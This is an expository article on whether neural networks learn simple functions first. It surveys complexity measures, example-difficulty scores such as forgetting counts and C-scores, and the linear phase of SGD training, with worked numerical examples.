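# Learning order as a measure of simplicity: do neural networks learn simple functions first?

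## What "simple" and "learned first" mean

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers. It learns from inputs paired with the right outputs, rather than following rules written by engineers. A training procedure changes the numbers a little at a time to bring the network's outputs closer to the right ones. A network learning to sort photographs gets some of them right early in training and others only much later. The sequence in which a network learns examples, patterns or skills is its *learning order*.

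Many researchers treat whatever a network learns early as simple and whatever it learns late as complex. This practice is based on *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions over complex ones. The dynamic version of this idea includes the further claim that networks learn simpler functions earlier in training. That claim can be tested only if "simple" means something other than "learned early".

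### Functions, parameters and gradient descent

A function assigns one output to every possible input. CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, such as cats, trucks and ships. A classifier for CIFAR-10 is a function that assigns one of the ten classes to every image of that size, including photographs that haven't been taken yet.

A network's adjustable numbers, called *parameters* or *weights*, determine which function it computes. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear step. Its output becomes an input to the next layer. Different weights usually give a different function, so adjusting the weights during training is a way of searching through functions.

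The usual search method is *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD). It starts from random or very small weights and draws one training example or a small batch at random. It compares the network's answers with the correct ones and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would shrink the error. It then moves each weight a short way in its direction and repeats with a new draw. The learning rate sets the size of these moves.

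A network with no hidden units shows the arithmetic. Let the input be three bits, and let the correct answer be 1 if the first bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network multiplies each bit by its own weight and adds. After each example, every weight changes by minus the learning rate times the error times that weight's own bit, where the error is the network's answer minus the correct one. With all weights starting at 0 and a learning rate of 0.5, four examples give:

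| Input | Correct answer | Network's answer | Error | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| 001 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0.25 |
| 110 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 011 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75, 0, 0 |

The weight on the first bit only rises, while the other two rise and then fall back. If an output above one half counts as "yes", the network now classifies all eight possible strings correctly, including four it was not trained on.

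### The random-label puzzle

*Generalization* means getting unseen inputs right, and it is hard to explain in large networks. These networks are usually *overparameterized*, meaning that they have many more parameters than training examples. Statisticians have long warned against this, because a model flexible enough to fit anything will also fit chance patterns in its data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the classical theory guarantees that training error is a good guide to error on new data when the class of functions a model can express has low *capacity*. Capacity measures how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary data.

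Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested the limits of that explanation. They replaced the labels of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with random ones, then trained an image network with 1,649,402 parameters, about 33 per image. It fitted the random labels perfectly but scored 9.78 percent on new images, no better than guessing. The same network, trained in the same way on the true labels, also fitted its training data perfectly and scored 85.75 percent on new images. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20 percent of random labels.

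Capacity cannot account for the 76-point gap, because the network and the training procedure were the same in both runs. The standard precautions against overfitting cannot account for it either, since randomly cropping the images and penalizing large weights raised the true-label score only from 85.75 to 89.05 percent. The runs differ in which function training arrived at, out of the enormous number that fit the training data.

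One proposed explanation for the results on both true and random labels is that training tends to arrive at a simple function. A fairly simple function fits the true labels and also works on new images, but no simple function fits the random labels, so the network ends up with something close to a memorized list.

The proposal is hard to make exact, though. There is a precise result for linear models like the one in the table but with more weights than examples. Infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data, and SGD started from zero converges to the one with the smallest *norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. That solution could be called the simplest, but a smaller norm doesn't always go with better generalization. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed images of handwritten digits, the norm of this solution rose from about 220 to 390 and the test error fell by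 half. They concluded that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure under which these huge models are simple.

Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a related objection. The classical theorems concern the capacity of a whole class of functions, whereas the newer explanations concern the simplicity of a single function. The three philosophers know of no comparable theorem that ties a single function's simplicity to generalization. Calling a property "simplicity" appeals to the authority of Occam's razor without establishing that connection. That seems right, so anyone who says that networks learn simple functions first needs to define "simple."

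### Measures that need no training

An *a priori complexity measure* scores a function's complexity without observing a network learn it. Several such measures are in use, and they are not equivalent, as *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) notes in its survey of the field. Two small rules that take strings of seven bits as input will illustrate the differences throughout.

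- *First bit*: is the first bit 1?
- *Parity*: is the sum of these three bits, the first three in the string, odd?

*Description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces the function. No procedure can compute it exactly, so researchers approximate it by compression. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) write a rule on seven bits as a string of its 128 answers and compute a Lempel–Ziv score, which is low when the string repeats itself. The first-bit rule gives 64 zeros and then 64 ones. Parity gives eight blocks of sixteen identical answers, in the order 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. Both strings are very regular, and each rule can be written as a one-line program.

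A known weakness of description length is that it depends on the language of description. A programming language with a built-in command for some bizarre function makes that function's description short. In a related approach, *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as a search for the rule that minimizes the total length of two descriptions, that of the rule and that of the data once the rule is known. On that account, learning favors a more complex rule only when there is enough data for the rule to shorten the data's description by more than its own extra length. The preferred rule can therefore change with the size of the dataset.

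*Frequency* applies to functions that can be written as a sum of waves. A low-frequency function changes slowly as the input changes, while a high-frequency function oscillates rapidly. For strings of bits, the counterpart of frequency is the number of bits that must be multiplied together. If 0 is written as +1 and 1 as −1, the first-bit rule is a single bit and parity is a product of three.

*Sensitivity* measures how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. For networks with continuous inputs, researchers compute it from derivatives. For bit strings, they can count the single-bit flips that reverse the answer. That count is one for the first-bit rule and three for parity, for every string.

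The *number of linear pieces* is a measure suited to networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), the most common kind of hidden unit. A ReLU outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise, so the network computes a function made of flat pieces joined at creases. The measure counts these pieces. The first-bit rule needs only one, while parity needs three because its value rises, falls and rises again as the sum of the three bits goes from 0 to 3.

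*Rank* and the *number of units* measure how much of the network a function uses. The rank of a layer's weight matrix is the number of independent combinations of its inputs that the layer passes on. The number of *effective units* is the number of hidden neurons, or of the corresponding parts in other kinds of network, needed to express what the network currently computes. Three rectified linear units (ReLUs) are enough for the parity of three bits, which equals ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2), where s is the sum of the bits. The first-bit rule needs no hidden units. Counting raw parameters instead would be a mistake. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the family of sine curves, which has infinite capacity even though its only adjustable number is the frequency.

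The two rules have nearly the same description length, but parity scores much higher than the first-bit rule on the other measures, often by three to one. Whether a network that learns the first-bit rule before parity has learned the simpler rule first therefore depends on the measure of simplicity.

### Learned first: examples, patterns and skills

Researchers record learning order for different kinds of things, most directly for single *examples*. For instance, they rank photographs by when in training the network begins to classify each one correctly.

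The measures above apply to functions, not directly to individual examples such as the early photographs. Suppose the labels follow the parity rule and the network outputs "odd" for every string early in training. It is then right about half the strings, including 0100110 but not 0000000. A ranking by learning time would therefore list the first string as easy and the second as hard, although the string of zeros is more regular. The simple thing here is the constant function the network computed at that point. The examples learned early are the ones this function happens to get right, and a different early function would have produced a different list.

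The second kind of record covers *whole functions or patterns*, and the a priori measures do apply to these. One way to make such a record is to train separate networks on separate target functions and compare how long each takes. Valle Pérez and colleagues did this for rules on seven bits and found that the number of training steps needed for a perfect fit rose almost linearly with the target's Lempel–Ziv score. They used a modified form of SGD because the ordinary form struggled to fit the more complex targets at all.

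The other way is to follow one network and ask which pattern its current function resembles. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) describe networks trained to recognize colored digits that learn the color well before the shape. For language models, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) collect findings in *Position* that early predictions follow the overall frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples. They also raise a doubt about all results of this kind. Networks may simply favor patterns that appear disproportionately often in the training data, and simple patterns may be common there because of the world itself or the way people collect data. The learning order would then reflect how often patterns occur rather than simplicity itself.

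*Skills* are the least precisely defined things to rank. A skill is an ability that a test can check, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Researchers find out when a model learned a skill by testing copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which a language model learned syntax before meaning. The order in which skills are learned is easy to observe but hard to compare with an independent measure of simplicity, because no one has a program for "grasp of meaning" whose length could be measured.

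The running example concerns functions, and both sides of the comparison are available for it. Gradient descent learns the first-bit rule almost at once, as the table of four updates suggests. It learns parity much later, because no weighted sum of the bits correlates with the answer, so the early updates have nothing to build on. Three hidden units are enough for parity, so the network's size doesn't explain the delay. The rule is also not hard to find by other means. Theodosis's lecture notes, *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*, show that for strings of d bits, about 2d examples are enough to work out which bits count, by solving a set of linear equations in which only odd and even matter.

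## Scoring examples by when they are learned

Most of the evidence on learning order is about individual examples, because any training run already produces the network's answers to them. Researchers must choose how to turn these answers into a score, for example whether to use the time of the first correct answer or of the last mistake, and how many runs to average. These choices have little effect on the overall ranking, but they can greatly change the rank of a particular example.

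### Recording right and wrong answers during training

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a small network on handwritten digits for one *epoch*, a single pass through the training data. They repeated this 100 times with new random starting weights and a new order of examples, and counted how often the network misclassified each of 1,000 examples. If all examples were equally hard, their error rates would differ only by chance, like the number of heads in repeated series of 100 coin tosses, with a standard deviation of at most five percentage points.

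The rates for real data varied far more than that. The network consistently got many examples right and many others wrong. When Arpit and colleagues replaced the images with random noise, the rates matched the coin-toss prediction closely. The rates for real images with random labels varied less than those for real data but more than chance would explain, which suggests that the network still used some patterns that the images share.

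They conjectured that simple patterns account for the easy examples. Because this is a claim about functions, they also measured the function the network was computing, using the *critical sample ratio*. An image is a critical sample if the network puts some near-copy of it in a different class, where a near-copy has every pixel within 0.3 of the original on a scale from 0 to 255. The ratio is the share of tested images that are critical samples. It is high when the boundaries between classes run close to many images, so it is related to the sensitivity measure in the previous section.

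On images outside the training set, the critical sample ratio rose gradually during training, then leveled off. It was higher for networks trained on noise than for networks trained on real data. In other runs, Arpit and colleagues randomly labeled 20 to 80 percent of the training images. The networks reached their best accuracy on new images before they had fitted the training set. As they then fitted the random labels, their accuracy on new images fell and the ratio climbed steeply.

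In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) tracked examples throughout training and counted *forgetting events*, in which the network misclassifies an example it had previously got right. An example is *unforgettable* if the network learns it at some point and never gets it wrong again. Checking every example after every update would take too much computation, so they checked each one only when it came up for training, which gives a lower bound on the number of forgetting events.

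In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 91.7 percent of examples were unforgettable in all five runs, compared with 31.3 percent in CIFAR-10. Scrambling the pixels of every digit in the same fixed way lowered the MNIST share to 75.3 percent. Scrambling removes no information, and a program that classifies the scrambled digits needs only one extra step to undo it. But it destroys local patterns, such as the bar of a 7, that a convolutional network, the standard design for images, is designed to detect. The share therefore depends partly on how well the data suit the network.

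Wrong labels also increase forgetting. Toneva and colleagues randomly changed the labels of 20 percent of the CIFAR-10 images, and none of the changed images was unforgettable. The same images were forgotten much less often when they kept their original labels.

The forgetting count is only a rough guide to learning order. Its rank correlation with when the network first got an example right was 0.56, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The network got many forgettable examples right within the first three or four presentations and then got them wrong later.

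Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) introduced a more direct measure, the *accessibility score*, in *Let's Agree to Agree*. They train many networks of the same design from different random starts and record, at each epoch, the share of networks that classify a given example correctly. The example's score is the average of these shares over all epochs. If every network gets an example wrong for the first 10 of 100 epochs and right from then on, its score is 0.9. If every network gets it right only in the last 10 epochs, its score is 0.1.

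### Scores computed without learning order

The *consistency score*, or C-score, doesn't involve learning time at all. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, define it by held-out accuracy, meaning accuracy on an example that the training set leaves out. For an example with input x and correct label y, draw a random training set D of n other examples, train a network on it, and check whether the network assigns y to x. Repeating this with many draws gives the accuracy at size n, and the C-score averages over sizes:

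C(x, y) = average over n of the probability that f(x; D) = y,

where f(x; D) is the answer for x from a network trained on D.

Five photographs and a very simple learner are enough to compute one by hand. The learner scores each photograph by how blue it is, and gives a new photograph the label of the training photograph closest in blueness. Photographs A and B show trucks and have blueness 2 and 4. C shows a ship in dry dock, with blueness 7. D and E show ships at sea, with blueness 16 and 18. The table gives the results for six training subsets. A dash marks a photograph that is in the subset and so doesn't count.

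| Training subset | A (truck, 2) | B (truck, 4) | C (ship, 7) | D (ship, 16) | E (ship, 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, D | – | right | wrong | – | right |
| B, E | right | – | wrong | right | – |
| C, E | wrong | wrong | – | right | – |
| A, B, D | – | – | wrong | – | right |
| A, C, E | – | right | – | right | – |
| B, D, E | right | – | wrong | – | – |
| Accuracy, subsets of two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0/2 | 2/2 | 1/1 |
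| Accuracy, subsets of three | 1/1 | 1/1 | 0/2 | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| **C-score** | **0.75** | **0.75** | **0** | **1** | **1** |

The learner misclassifies C every time because C's nearest neighbor is always a truck. If the collection also held two more ships in dry dock, with blueness 6 and 8, C's score would rise even though the photograph hadn't changed. This learner has no training steps and so no learning order, yet every photograph has a C-score. Any connection between the C-score and learning order therefore has to be found by experiment.

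The computation for neural networks follows the same pattern on a much larger scale. Covering every possible size of training set for CIFAR-10 would take more than two trillion networks. Jiang and colleagues trained 18,000, using 2,000 random subsets at each of nine sizes from 10 to 90 percent of the data, and tested each network on all the images it hadn't seen. The highest-scoring photographs tend to be centered close-ups of typical objects. The lowest-scoring include mislabeled images, ambiguous ones and odd cases such as a fallen bottle. Even networks trained on 90 percent of the data got some of these right less often than guessing would, because the patterns in the other images led them to predict the wrong class.

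Jiang and colleagues then trained a network on CIFAR-10 and measured how fast it learned each image. Their best measure was the probability that the network gave to the correct class, averaged from the start of training up to a given epoch. Its rank correlation with the C-score reached about 0.9. The correlation is informative because the C-score describes images held out of training, while learning speed describes images in the training set. Forgetting counts correlated slightly less well with the C-score and took more epochs to reach their peak correlation.

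Pixel distances between images were a poor stand-in for the C-score. Jiang and colleagues tested four versions of the idea that an image with many close neighbors of its own class should be easy. On CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the rank correlations with the C-score lay between −0.10 and 0.15. Distances inside a trained network did better, provided that neighbors from other classes counted against the image. The pixel distances were the only stand-ins in the comparison that needed no trained network, so none of the measures that could be computed before training predicted the C-score of individual images.

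The spread in learning speed also depends on the training method. With SGD and a high initial learning rate, the network barely learned the lowest-scoring images in the early epochs. With Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight, the network learned the groups at more similar speeds.

*Prediction depth* measures how many layers a trained network needs to settle on an answer for an image. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, place a probe at the input and after successive layers. Each probe finds the 30 training images whose representations at that point are closest to the image's and predicts their most common label. The prediction depth is the first layer at which that probe and all later ones agree with the network's final answer. If the probes predict cat, dog, ship, ship, ship, with the input counted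 as layer 0, and the final answer is ship, the depth is 2.

Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on each of several image data sets, holding out a random tenth of the data each time. On average, networks settled on their final answers earlier in training for images with low prediction depth. The 250 networks also gave more consistent answers for these images. Those answers could be wrong, because prediction depth is defined by the network's own final answer rather than the correct label. When an image has low depth and a low C-score, nearly every network gives it the same class, and that class differs from the label.

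### How far the rankings agree

Rankings of examples are very similar across networks, as long as the networks resemble each other and are trained on natural data. The table lists the main correlations.

| What is compared | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting counts in two runs with different random seeds | 0.89 on average | Toneva and colleagues |
| Accessibility on ImageNet, two groups of ResNet-50 networks | 0.99 | Hacohen and colleagues |
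| Accessibility on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet | 0.97 | Hacohen and colleagues |
| Accessibility on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and AlexNet | 0.87 | Hacohen and colleagues |
| C-scores on CIFAR-10, one convolutional design and three others | above 0.91 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Learning order on CIFAR-10, neural networks and AdaBoost on pixels | 0.35 | Hacohen and colleagues |
| Learning order on CIFAR-10, neural networks and AdaBoost on a trained network's features | 0.05 | Hacohen and colleagues |

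ResNet-50 and AlexNet are both convolutional networks, but AlexNet misclassifies 45 percent of ImageNet test images and ResNet-50 only 24 percent. ResNet-50 first learns the images that AlexNet learns and then goes on to others. Hacohen and colleagues also compared 27 ResNet-50 networks with each other and found that, after a few epochs, most ImageNet images were ones that all 27 got right or all 27 got wrong. When they trained networks on different random parts of the training data, the order in which the networks learned a common test set hardly changed. Networks that sorted programming questions by language agreed in the same way.

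AdaBoost is a classifier that grows by adding simple linear rules one at a time, so it also learns to classify examples correctly in some order. That order was largely unrelated to the order in which neural networks learned them, even when AdaBoost used features from a trained network, which raised its accuracy sharply. The images and labels alone therefore do not determine the order. The architecture of the neural network matters too. Baldock and colleagues found that prediction depth agreed more closely between two convolutional networks than between a convolutional network and a fully connected one, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer.

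The shared order can also disappear. Hacohen and colleagues made a data set of striped patches in 12 overlapping classes, which differed in orientation and color, and networks of the same design learned the patches in different orders. The same happened with points from two heavily overlapping bell-shaped clouds, and with photographs of small mammals with shuffled labels. So training by SGD doesn't produce a common order by itself, though they found one in every real data set they tested with its original labels.

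A correlation over tens of thousands of examples is weak evidence about the position of any one of them. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained 40 copies of a network on CIFAR-10 and computed eight difficulty scores, including forgetting counts and the epoch after which the network always classifies the image correctly. They then measured how much an image's rank changes between two averages of five runs each. The median change was 3 to 10 percent of the data set, depending on the score, or 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000. When they split the images into an easy half and a hard half, 5 to 20 percent of images landed in different halves. Hard images generally varied more than easy ones. Statements about when networks learn a group of images are fairly safe, but ranking a single image reliably takes many more than five runs.

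The scores agree well with one another. Kwok and colleagues added two scores from earlier work, and after averaging over runs, every pair of the ten had a rank correlation above 0.6. In a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of measurements varies together, one component accounted for about 85 percent of the variation, with nearly equal weight on every score. Kwok and colleagues interpret this component as a common notion of difficulty. Several of the scores are different summaries of the same network outputs, which accounts for some of the agreement. The analysis also covered only training images, and they expect a second kind of difficulty to appear for images outside the training set.

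They found systematic differences between network designs too. For each image, they tested whether its average score differed between two kinds of network, then selected the eight images with the most significant differences. For most scores, those eight were enough to tell a ResNet from a VGG network, another convolutional design, without error. The eight least sensitive images did no better than chance. The most sensitive images were visibly harder, so rankings from different networks are least interchangeable for hard examples, which are learned late.

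Language models also learn examples in a consistent order during preference training, a late stage of their training. In this stage, a model that already answers questions trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded the step after which the model's preference for the better answer, measured relative to the model before this stage, stayed above a fixed threshold. They used 300 pairs outside the training data so that the order of presentation couldn't affect the result.

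Gao and colleagues used four models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters and ran each one ten times on different random subsets of the data. The order in which the models came to prefer the better answer in each pair was consistent across runs. For each model, this order also had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 with the loss on the pairs after training. All four models had already been trained on enormous amounts of text, so some of the shared order may come from that earlier training.

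### What the rest of the data set contributes

A network could learn an example early because of something in the example itself, or because many other examples resemble it. A linear network with two inputs and no hidden units shows that resemblance alone can make an example learned earlier. Three training examples have the input 10, one has the input 01, and the correct answer for all four is 1. Each update averages the changes that would correct the four examples, so the first input's weight moves by three quarters of the learning rate times the error on 10, and the second input's weight moves by one quarter of the learning rate times the error on 01. With weights starting at 0 and a learning rate of 0.5, the answer for 10 passes one half after two updates, and the answer for 01 after six. If the network trains on either example alone, its answer for that example passes one half after two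 updates.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) bases a theory of generalization on how the gradients of different examples combine. The gradient of an example gives the direction in which moving the weights changes the error on that example fastest. Training averages these gradients, so similar ones add up and the network quickly learns what their examples have in common, while gradients that resemble no others are diluted. On this account, easy examples are those whose gradients align with many others.

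To test this, they used ResNet-50 networks to sort ImageNet photographs into easy ones, which the network reliably learned early, and difficult ones, which it reliably learned late. Each group had 500,000 images for training and 50,000 for testing. Gradients were much more alike in the easy group. Liu, Lin and Jaggi (2021), in *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation*, also found that gradients are more alike among easy examples than among difficult ones. They add that networks learn both kinds at the same time but make faster progress on the easy ones.

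Chatterjee and Zielinski tested whether easy photographs have some property of their own, such as a larger gradient, that speeds up learning. They trained a network on a single photograph at a time, taken from either the easy or the hard group, and counted the steps needed to fit it. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Easy photographs were learned faster only when the network trained on enough of them together. This implies that an example's difficulty depends on its relation to the rest of the data set.

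However, training a network on a single photograph would not reveal whether some photographs are harder to tell apart from those in other classes. The network can fit its one photograph by giving every input the same label, which works equally well for easy and hard photographs.

Jiang and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 images from all the classes into groups by C-score. Far more images had high scores than low ones, so they cut every group to about 400 images and trained a new network on what remained. The network learned the high-scoring groups more slowly than before, because many of the similar images that had helped it learn them were gone. It learned the lowest group faster, passing 30 percent accuracy near epoch 50, compared with less than 20 percent before the cut. Many of the groups' learning curves overlapped, but the highest and lowest stayed clearly apart, perhaps because the top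 images still resemble one another closely while the bottom ones are odd in many different ways. *Empirical Study of Easy and Hard Examples in CNN Training* (2019) likewise reports that easy images look alike and hard ones are visually diverse.

Example scores therefore depend in large part on how common an example's type is in the training data, so the doubt that Biderman and colleagues raise about frequent patterns applies to single examples too. Regularity also depends on what the network can detect. Jiang and colleagues describe a picture of a red lake and a purple forest, which would be an outlier for most networks but could be ordinary for one that detects only shades of gray.

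Chatterjee and Zielinski question whether gradient descent learns functions in order of complexity. The network fits more examples as training proceeds, beginning with those that have the most in common, so its function may look increasingly complicated only because it has to pass through more points. Both explanations predict the rise in the critical sample ratio that Arpit and colleagues observed, so that result doesn't help us choose between them.

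They also test directly whether early examples are the ones that a simple boundary can separate. If so, early examples should lie far from the boundary and late examples close to it, and a network trained only on the late examples should learn the boundary in detail and classify the early ones easily. But a network trained on the hard ImageNet photographs got only 17 percent of the easy test photographs right, compared with 71 percent for a network trained on other easy ones. This counts against the simple geometric account, but not necessarily against every version of the claim that networks learn simple functions first. Jiang and colleagues found that the lowest-scoring ImageNet photographs are highly ambiguous, often with the object barely visible. Training mostly on such photographs would teach a network little about ordinary ones, even if gradient descent did learn simpler functions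 first.

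## How much of early learning a linear classifier explains

Scores for single examples don't show which function a network is computing when it gets the early examples right. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) compared the network's answers with those of a *linear classifier*. The small network in the table of four updates is a linear classifier because it compares a weighted sum with a threshold to decide whether to answer "yes". They report that a linear classifier accounts for almost all of a network's early improvement.

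### Performance correlation

How often two classifiers agree is a poor measure of what they have in common, because if each gets 90 percent of yes-or-no questions right, they must agree on at least 80 percent of them, however differently they work. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore measured success in bits of information about the correct label.

*Entropy*, written H, measures uncertainty. A yes-or-no label has an entropy of 1 bit if both values are equally likely. If a classifier is wrong with probability e, whichever answer it gives, the uncertainty that remains once we know its answer is

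h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

This is 0 for a classifier that is never wrong and 1 for one that guesses. The *mutual information* between a classifier's answers F and the labels Y is the amount by which knowing F reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(F;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|F).

Here H(Y|F) is the average uncertainty about the label that remains once we know F. *Conditional mutual information* is the further reduction that F provides if we already know the answers L of another classifier:

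I(F;Y|L) = H(Y|L) − H(Y|F,L).

The *performance correlation* of F and L is the difference between the two:

μ(F;L) = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L).

When L is the simpler classifier, μ is the part of the network's information about the labels that L already accounts for. It also equals I(L;Y) − I(L;Y|F), so it can't exceed either classifier's information about the labels.

Suppose two classes are equally common, a linear classifier is 80 percent accurate, and networks A and B are each 90 percent accurate. All three make mistakes equally often in each class. Network A is right wherever the linear classifier is right, while network B makes its mistakes independently of the linear classifier.

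| Out of 100 images | Both right | Only the network right | Only the linear classifier right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 80 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Network B | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 |

The linear classifier's predictions leave h(0.2) = 0.722 bits of uncertainty about the labels, so they provide 0.278 bits of information. Each network's predictions leave h(0.1) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so they provide 0.531 bits.

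Network A agrees with the linear classifier on 90 images, and both are wrong on 10 of these, which leaves h(10/90) = 0.503 bits of uncertainty. On the other 10 images the network is always right, so no uncertainty remains. The average over all 100 images is 0.9 × 0.503 = 0.453 bits. The network adds 0.722 − 0.453 = 0.269 bits to what the linear classifier provides, so μ = 0.531 − 0.269 = 0.262.

Network B agrees with the linear classifier on 74 images, and both get 2 of these wrong, which leaves 0.179 bits of uncertainty about the label. They disagree on 26 images, and the network gets 18 of these right, which leaves 0.890 bits. The average, weighted by the number of images, is 0.364 bits, so the network adds 0.358 bits of information about the label beyond what the linear classifier provides, and μ = 0.173.

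Network B's performance correlation μ with the linear classifier is well above zero, even though the two are related only in that both are usually right. A value of μ therefore means little without a baseline for classifiers of the same accuracy.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), one reviewer asked why the mutual information between F and L would not suffice. In the final version, Nakkiran and colleagues respond with the example of a network that outputs a linear classifier's answers with random noise added. The noise makes I(F;L) small, even though all of the network's information about the labels comes from the linear classifier. For this network, μ correctly equals I(F;Y).

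The same reviewer wondered whether μ would look similar for a network that first learned exactly the images the linear classifier gets wrong. It would not, as an example with 100 images shows. If the linear classifier got 20 wrong, and a 90 percent accurate network got all 20 of those and 70 of the other 80 right, μ would be only 0.085 bits. The reviewer later accepted the measure but still doubted that the empirical findings were new, since earlier work had found that networks learn low frequencies first.

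Performance correlation can be negative. For example, the label could be the parity of two random bits, with F equal to one bit and L equal to the other. Neither classifier predicts the label alone, but together they determine it, so μ is −1 bit. Nakkiran and colleagues note that this can't happen when both classifiers are reasonably accurate.

### The linear phase

Nakkiran and colleagues used four two-class tasks. Three involve images: separating the digits 0–4 from 5–9, animals from objects in CIFAR-10, and the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. The last split has no natural dividing line, since both halves contain animals and vehicles. The fourth task is synthetic. Each input x is a list of 100 random numbers, and the label is the sign of w·x + sin(w′·x), where w and w′ are fixed perpendicular directions. A linear classifier can capture the first term but not the sine term.

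They trained convolutional networks on the images and a fully connected network on the synthetic task, using plain SGD with a small learning rate, and repeated each experiment ten times. They call the steps up to T₀ the first phase. T₀ is the step at which the network first has as much information about the labels as the linear classifier does.

They claim that in "natural settings", meaning the networks, starting weights and data that people use in practice, μ stays close to the network's total information about the labels during the first phase. They also claim that μ then levels off near the linear classifier's information and doesn't shrink much, even when the network goes on to fit every training example.

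The baseline is a random classifier that has the same amount of information about the labels as the linear classifier but makes its mistakes independently of the network. The table gives μ divided by I(F;Y) at T₀, which is the share of the network's information that each comparison classifier accounts for.

| Task | Accuracy of best linear classifier | Share explained by linear classifier | Share explained by random classifier |
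|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Animals or objects | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| First five or last five classes | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Synthetic wave | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

These figures come from the appendix. In the main text, Nakkiran and colleagues report 0.80 against 0.31 for the first five classes against the last five. This is probably a mistake. Two classifiers with 58 percent accuracy and independent errors would have a share of about 0.03, close to the 0.02 in the appendix. They would need an accuracy between 75 and 80 percent to have a share of 0.31.

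A share of 0.74 to 0.80 is somewhat less than "almost all". Two classifiers that are each 75 percent accurate and have a share of 0.80 disagree on about 15 percent of images, compared with 37.5 percent if their mistakes were independent. So by the end of the first phase, the network resembles the linear classifier far more than it would by chance, but still differs from it on a fair number of images. The evidence is weakest for the digits, where two classifiers of that accuracy overlap a lot anyway.

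The claim concerns only the network's answers on the data, so its boundary between the classes can be curved. Nakkiran and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained on points that lie almost on a line, labelled by a linear rule with 10 percent noise. After a few hundred steps, the network's answers on the data closely match a linear classifier's, but its boundary away from the data is strongly curved. A measure that depends on the function everywhere, such as the number of linear pieces, could therefore be high even in the linear phase.

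### Whether the linear part persists

The later plateau in μ is weaker evidence than it looks, because any network that becomes very accurate will show a plateau near I(L;Y). If a network gets every test image right, the linear classifier's answer adds no information about the label, so I(L;Y|F) is 0 and μ equals I(L;Y), whatever the network learned first and whether or not it kept it. The plateau was therefore almost guaranteed on the digits, which networks classify with few mistakes. It is more informative for the first and last five classes, where the accuracy in the published plot goes no higher than about 68 percent.

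Nakkiran and colleagues also prove a version of the claim in a simplified model. Each input has one informative coordinate, which matches the label except in a fraction p of cases, and one coordinate chosen at random from a very large number. With few training examples, almost no two share a random coordinate, so a linear classifier can use these coordinates to memorize the exceptions. New examples almost never have the same random coordinates as the training examples. If training starts from the classifier that relies on the informative coordinate, SGD reaches perfect training accuracy and keeps an accuracy of about 1 − p on new data.

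That classifier stays linear throughout training, so the theorem doesn't cover what happens when a network moves on to nonlinear functions. The starting weights also matter. In another experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues prepared two sets of starting weights that each gave 88 percent accuracy on the training set. They got one from 100 ordinary steps of SGD and the other by fitting the training set along with extra randomly labeled points. When they trained from the second set of weights, the network fitted the training set, but its accuracy on new data did not improve.

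Keeping the linear part isn't always an advantage. Theodosis describes two data sets that a network can represent equally easily, one of which also has a strong but imperfect linear classifier. That data set is much harder to learn with SGD, because the network has trouble leaving the linear solution once it gets there. Grokking, in which a network does well on unseen data only long after fitting its training data, also challenges the idea that the part that generalizes is learned early and kept.

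### Comparison with deeper networks

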